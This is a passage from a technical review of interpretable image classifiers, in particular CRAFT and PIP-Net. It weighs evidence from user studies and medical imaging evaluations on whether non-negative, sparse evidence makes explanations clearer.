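A second line of work tests whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF to find concepts in a trained network. It crops the pictures that the network assigns to a class and factorizes the activations of those crops. For the class "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. In another example, a ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the error to a concept for dirt and one for ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow.

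The test with people followed an existing benchmark with three scenarios. Participants studied a small set of pictures with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then tried to predict its output for new pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the resulting score, utility, as a measure of how well explanations help people find rules that carry over to new cases. Fel and colleagues found that CRAFT did significantly better in two of the three scenarios. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also lists a condition in which people saw only the concepts, without the maps showing where each one appears in a picture.

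The other methods in this benchmark were heatmaps, so the result favours concepts over heatmaps. It can't show whether non-negative concepts are better than signed ones, because every version of CRAFT used NMF. Fel and colleagues chose NMF partly because earlier work had found its concepts meaningful to people, so they assumed this advantage from the start.

CRAFT also ranks concepts in a way that hides the sign of their effect. It uses total Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output $y$ depends on a concept. For concept $i$ with strength $u_i$, the index is

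$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid u_{\neq i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)},$$

where $u_{\neq i}$ stands for all the other concepts. Suppose that $y = 4u_1 - 4u_2$ and that the two concepts vary independently and equally. Both then have an index of 0.5, just as they would if the minus were a plus. A high index tells people that a concept matters, but they have to work out from the examples whether it counts for the class or against it.

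Two further experiments with people concerned concepts that are hard to understand. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that activate such a concept most and factorizes them again, using activations from an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues report that participants found the resulting sub-concepts more coherent. They suspect that the last layers of a classifier merge everything belonging to one class. If so, a non-negative factorization of those layers will return the merged concepts. This fits the tendency of one-hot labels to produce class detectors.

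### How much of the benefit comes from sparsity

NMF concepts are usually sparse as well as non-negative, so people may find them clearer simply because there is less to look at. The sparse last layers of Wong and colleagues help to separate the two, because their weights can have either sign. The method freezes a trained network and fits a new last layer with an elastic net, which adds a penalty to the usual loss $L$:

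$$\min_W \; L(W) + \lambda \sum_{c,k} \Bigl( \alpha\, |w_{ck}| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\, w_{ck}^2 \Bigr).$$

The first term of the penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ controls how many stay nonzero. The penalty is the same for a weight of −0.5 as for a weight of 0.5, so it doesn't push the layer toward positive evidence.

Wong and colleagues designed experiments in which people predicted a model's behaviour, looked for spurious correlations it had learned and checked explanations of its mistakes. They conclude that sparse layers make deep networks easier to debug. If short explanations help people even when some weights are negative, then any benefit of PIP-Net over an ordinary dense layer would be partly due to sparsity rather than non-negativity. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that compares signed and non-negative layers of equal sparsity.

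Work on word vectors has the same difficulty. In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues tested vectors whose entries were non-negative and mostly zero. They showed people a few words that scored high on one dimension, along with a word that didn't belong, and asked them to find the odd one out. People can do this reliably only if the other words share a theme they recognise. But the method imposed both constraints at once, so its success is only weak evidence about the effect of non-negativity alone. A theme shared by words is also different from a visual pattern in a photograph.

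Psychology gives some independent reason to expect that people find positive evidence easier to use. In 1980, Newman, Wolff and Hearst found that adults learned a rule more easily when a distinguishing symbol appeared on the correct displays than when it appeared on the incorrect ones. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect. In 1972, Clark and Chase showed that people take longer to check whether a sentence matches a picture when the sentence is negative, such as "the star isn't above the plus", than when it is positive.

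These findings apply only partly to classifiers. The people in the 1980 experiment had to discover the rule themselves, whereas an explanation can mark each piece of evidence as for or against a class. Users of a non-negative layer also still need some negative reasoning, because a feature can favour a rival class.

### What users made of PIP-Net's patterns

PIP-Net allows only positive evidence, and its explanations consist of patches that people are supposed to recognise. *Personalized Interpretability* starts from the observation that they often can't, because one prototype may combine a bird's throat with heads of a different colour. The remedy, called YoursProtoP, lets users split such a prototype in two:

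1. A program looks through the patches that activate each prototype most, and searches for groups that are similar within themselves but different from each other.
2. The user decides whether the prototype is inconsistent, and if so labels each patch as concept A, concept B or something else.
3. The method copies the prototype and its class weights, then trains one copy on the patches for A and the other on those for B. The rest of the network stays fixed during this step.

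PIP-Net divides each image cell among its prototypes, so raising one prototype copy's share of a cell lowers the other copy's. The class weights remain non-negative.

The study recruited 54 people through the website Prolific, 18 for each of three image datasets: CUB, Stanford Cars and a set of cat and dog breeds. Each group judged the ten prototypes that the program ranked as most inconsistent.

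| Pictures | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Judged more consistent after the split | Agreement between users on the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The program had picked out the worst PIP-Net prototypes, so the first column doesn't mean that nine out of ten of all prototypes are unclear. It shows that a classifier with strictly non-negative weights can still learn patterns that most people regard as mixtures. On the pets, users agreed on only half of the labels, possibly because some of those prototypes combined more than two concepts.

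The second column is weaker evidence because participants had just called a prototype inconsistent and sorted its patches themselves, which gave them reason to approve of the resulting split. A control group that rated random splits would show how much of the approval came from doing the task.

Purity, an automatic measure, gave a similar result. It is the share of a prototype's top patches that show the same body part, according to the labels in CUB. For the ten bird prototypes that the program split without user input, purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

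Purity also depends heavily on the network that supplies the features. PIP-Net scored 0.63 with a ResNet-50 and 0.84 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, with non-negative class weights in both cases. That gap is slightly larger than the one between PIP-Net and ProtoPNet on the same ResNet-50 (0.63 against 0.44). If people find PIP-Net's patches clear, the choice of network may therefore explain this more than the sign of the weights does. Splitting would also work in a signed classifier, so the user study doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of layer.

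### Expert review of medical classifiers

In medicine, experts can compare a classifier's patterns with signs they already use. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, did this for ankle and hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital, with the help of a trauma surgeon. The training labels recorded only whether a study showed a fracture, but the prototype that appeared most often in the ankle pictures detected fibula fractures, mainly of the most common type in the standard classification. A few other prototypes responded to soft tissue with no apparent medical relevance, and one hip prototype was below the actual fracture in some pictures.

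One surgeon can show that certain patterns make medical sense, but not how often doctors in general would recognise them. The surgeon also had no comparison patterns from a classifier that allows negative weights.

Nauta and colleagues then corrected a classifier by hand. In their skin cancer pictures, half of the benign lesions appeared next to coloured calibration patches, while none of the malignant ones did. PIP-Net had learned 43 prototypes related to these patches. On a test set with patches pasted into pictures of malignant lesions, PIP-Net's accuracy on those pictures fell from 67.0% to 9.1%. Setting the weights of the 43 prototypes to zero brought it back up to 65.7%.

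A weight can be set to zero in a signed layer too, but the direction of the effect is easier to predict in a purely additive one. Removing evidence for "benign" can only lower the benign score, so it can only make "malignant" more likely. This fits the results on the original test pictures, where the classifier recognised slightly more malignant lesions after the correction (69.3% instead of 67.0%) and slightly fewer benign ones (96.7% instead of 97.7%). The researchers used existing outlines of the patches to help identify such prototypes, so the experiment didn't measure whether doctors could find and remove them themselves.

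Other medical studies use an expert's annotations instead of the expert's judgement. *PiPViT* uses 105 retinal scans with 1,132 boxes marking drusen, small deposits beneath the retina. It measures how well a classifier's drusen prototype matches the boxes using average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the prototype finds more boxes with fewer false alarms.

| Classifier | Class weights | Average precision |
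|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | either sign | 0.272 |
| PiPViT | non-negative | 0.227 |
| PIP-Net | non-negative | 0.023 |

PiPViT and PIP-Net use the same non-negativity constraint on the weights, but their scores differ by a factor of ten. PIP-Net's prototype responded to small, typical fragments of the drusen rather than their full extent. ProtoPNet scored highest, although the researchers found its maps coarse and judged PiPViT's outlines more precise. All three models distinguished scans with drusen from normal scans almost perfectly, so accurate classification did not ensure that a prototype covered the lesions.

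Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) score mammogram prototypes in a similar way in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*. One of their measures, relevance, is the share of prototypes whose strongest patches include the centre of an annotated abnormality. They found that ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++ were about as accurate as ordinary networks, but judged the prototypes "not yet sufficient" in relevance, purity and variety. Measures like this are hard to apply to a class of healthy images, because a prototype that correctly recognises normal tissue never overlaps an abnormality and is therefore counted as irrelevant.

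### Classes defined by an absence

"Healthy" is a difficult class for a layer that can only add evidence, because a healthy ankle has no feature that a broken one lacks, apart from being unbroken. If the classifier learned patterns only for fractures, an image of a healthy ankle would score zero for both classes. This is another case of the nested classes problem, in this case with almost no features in the healthy class.

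The simplest way to let the classifier recognize healthy pictures without negative weights would be to add a constant to the healthy class's score. The classifier would then label a picture healthy unless the evidence of disease exceeded the constant, so it would also label a photograph of a cat healthy. PIP-Net has no such constant, which Nauta and colleagues count as an advantage because the classifier can abstain when it finds no evidence for any class.

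In their hip X-rays, 20 of PIP-Net's 42 prototypes for "fracture" responded only to a view that the hospital takes of immobile patients in the emergency room. Immobile patients often have a broken hip, so PIP-Net used the view itself as evidence of a fracture. After the researchers disabled these prototypes, about half of the pictures with that view scored zero for both classes. In such cases PIP-Net abstains and leaves the decision to a doctor, whereas a classifier that defaulted to "healthy" when it found no evidence of a fracture would have classified these patients as healthy.

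The price is that PIP-Net has to find positive signs of health, and its pooling step makes this harder. Let $d_i$ be a number between 0 and 1 for how damaged region $i$ looks. A picture shows disease if any region is damaged, so the largest value, $\max_i d_i$, is the right summary. It shows health only if every region is intact, which calls for the smallest value of $1 - d_i$:

$$\min_i (1 - d_i) = 1 - \max_i d_i.$$

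PIP-Net keeps the largest value of every feature, so a feature for intact bone would instead report

$$\max_i (1 - d_i) = 1 - \min_i d_i.$$

If three regions of a bone have damage of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the correct value for health is 0.1, but the feature gives 0.9 because most of the bone is fine.

A prototype can avoid this error if it responds only to the place where damage would show. In the ankle X-rays, a highly weighted prototype for "no fracture" was always located at the joint where the tibia, fibula and talus meet. Nauta and colleagues find this reasonable, since the most common fractures of the fibula usually end there. Because there is only one region, the largest and smallest values are the same. This prototype can still miss a fracture elsewhere, so the evidence from the fracture prototypes must also be strong enough to outweigh the "no fracture" evidence.

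De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *PIPNet3D*, extended PIP-Net to three-dimensional brain scans and trained it to distinguish 243 people with Alzheimer's disease from 307 without cognitive impairment. They trained five versions on different parts of the data. Two radiologists rated all 35 prototypes from 1 to 6, and a prototype counted as coherent if its average rating was at least 3.5. The table gives the average share of coherent prototypes over the five versions.

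| Statement that the radiologists rated | Healthy prototypes | Alzheimer's prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype lies in a region that the disease typically affects | 54% | 87% |
| It looks normal if it supports "healthy", abnormal if it supports "Alzheimer's" | 93% | 77% |
| The class that it supports is correct | 93% | 87% |

The healthy prototypes usually showed normal tissue, but often in places that a radiologist wouldn't check for Alzheimer's disease. De Santi and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training scheme requires evidence for every class, even one defined by the absence of abnormalities. This is plausible, because normal tissue is everywhere in a healthy brain and the training doesn't specify which parts are informative.

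These percentages are based on few prototypes. The shares for the individual versions imply that 10 of 18 healthy prototypes and 15 of 17 Alzheimer's prototypes were in a typical region, and the five versions shared much of their training data. The healthy prototypes' high score in the second row is also less meaningful than it seems, because a patch of normal tissue passes easily. One healthy prototype still clearly failed, because both radiologists saw enlarged ventricles in it. These are a sign of Alzheimer's disease, so the classifier was counting a symptom as evidence of health.

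The researchers also removed the prototypes whose patterns the radiologists found incoherent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, stayed at 82%, compared with 80% for an ordinary ResNet of the same kind. The radiologists saw no prototypes from a signed version of the classifier, which might have used fewer healthy patterns or none.

Chest X-rays are harder still, because one image can show several findings. *MedicalPatchNet* reports an attempt to train PIP-Net on 14 labels. AUROC is the probability that an image with a given label scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. PIP-Net reached an AUROC of 0.84 for "No Finding" and 0.61 for "Support Devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, but produced no meaningful predictions for the other 12 labels.

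PIP-Net thus learned the healthy label best, which seems to contradict the difficulty just described. A likely reason is its training loss. *MedicalPatchNet* points out that PIP-Net's loss makes the classes compete as if each picture had only one label, although many diseases occur together. This affects "No Finding" least, because by definition it doesn't share a picture with a disease.

The researchers offer several other hypotheses for the collapse, including that non-negative weights, strong sparsity pressure and the removal of weak activations together cut some labels off from all prototypes early in training. They didn't test these hypotheses separately, and they used the default settings of the published code. ProtoPNet, whose weights can be negative, did no better than chance on average (0.50), so non-negativity can't be the whole explanation.

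The paper's own classifier handles absence with signed evidence. It cuts the X-ray into 64 square patches, and for each label a network gives every patch a score $z_i$ on its own. The probability of the label is

$$\sigma\Bigl(\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

Normal tissue can have a negative score for a disease, so the classifier can reject the diagnosis without positive evidence of health. Its average AUROC on the ten findings for which radiologists had drawn outlines was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network.

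A map shows patches that support the label in red and patches that count against it in blue. The most strongly highlighted point fell inside the radiologists' outlines in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM and 81.4% for a radiologist. But positive and negative scores can again cancel each other. If four patches score +16 and the other 60 score −1, the average is only 0.06, which gives a probability of 52%. Someone who noticed only the four red patches would expect a far more certain diagnosis.

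*MedicalPatchNet* describes its explanations as accessible to people who are not AI experts, but it didn't test them with readers. Radiologists routinely use normal findings to rule out a disease, so they may well find the blue patches useful, since these mark evidence against a diagnosis. An experiment could show radiologists the same X-rays with and without this evidence, and compare how well they predict the classifier's mistakes.
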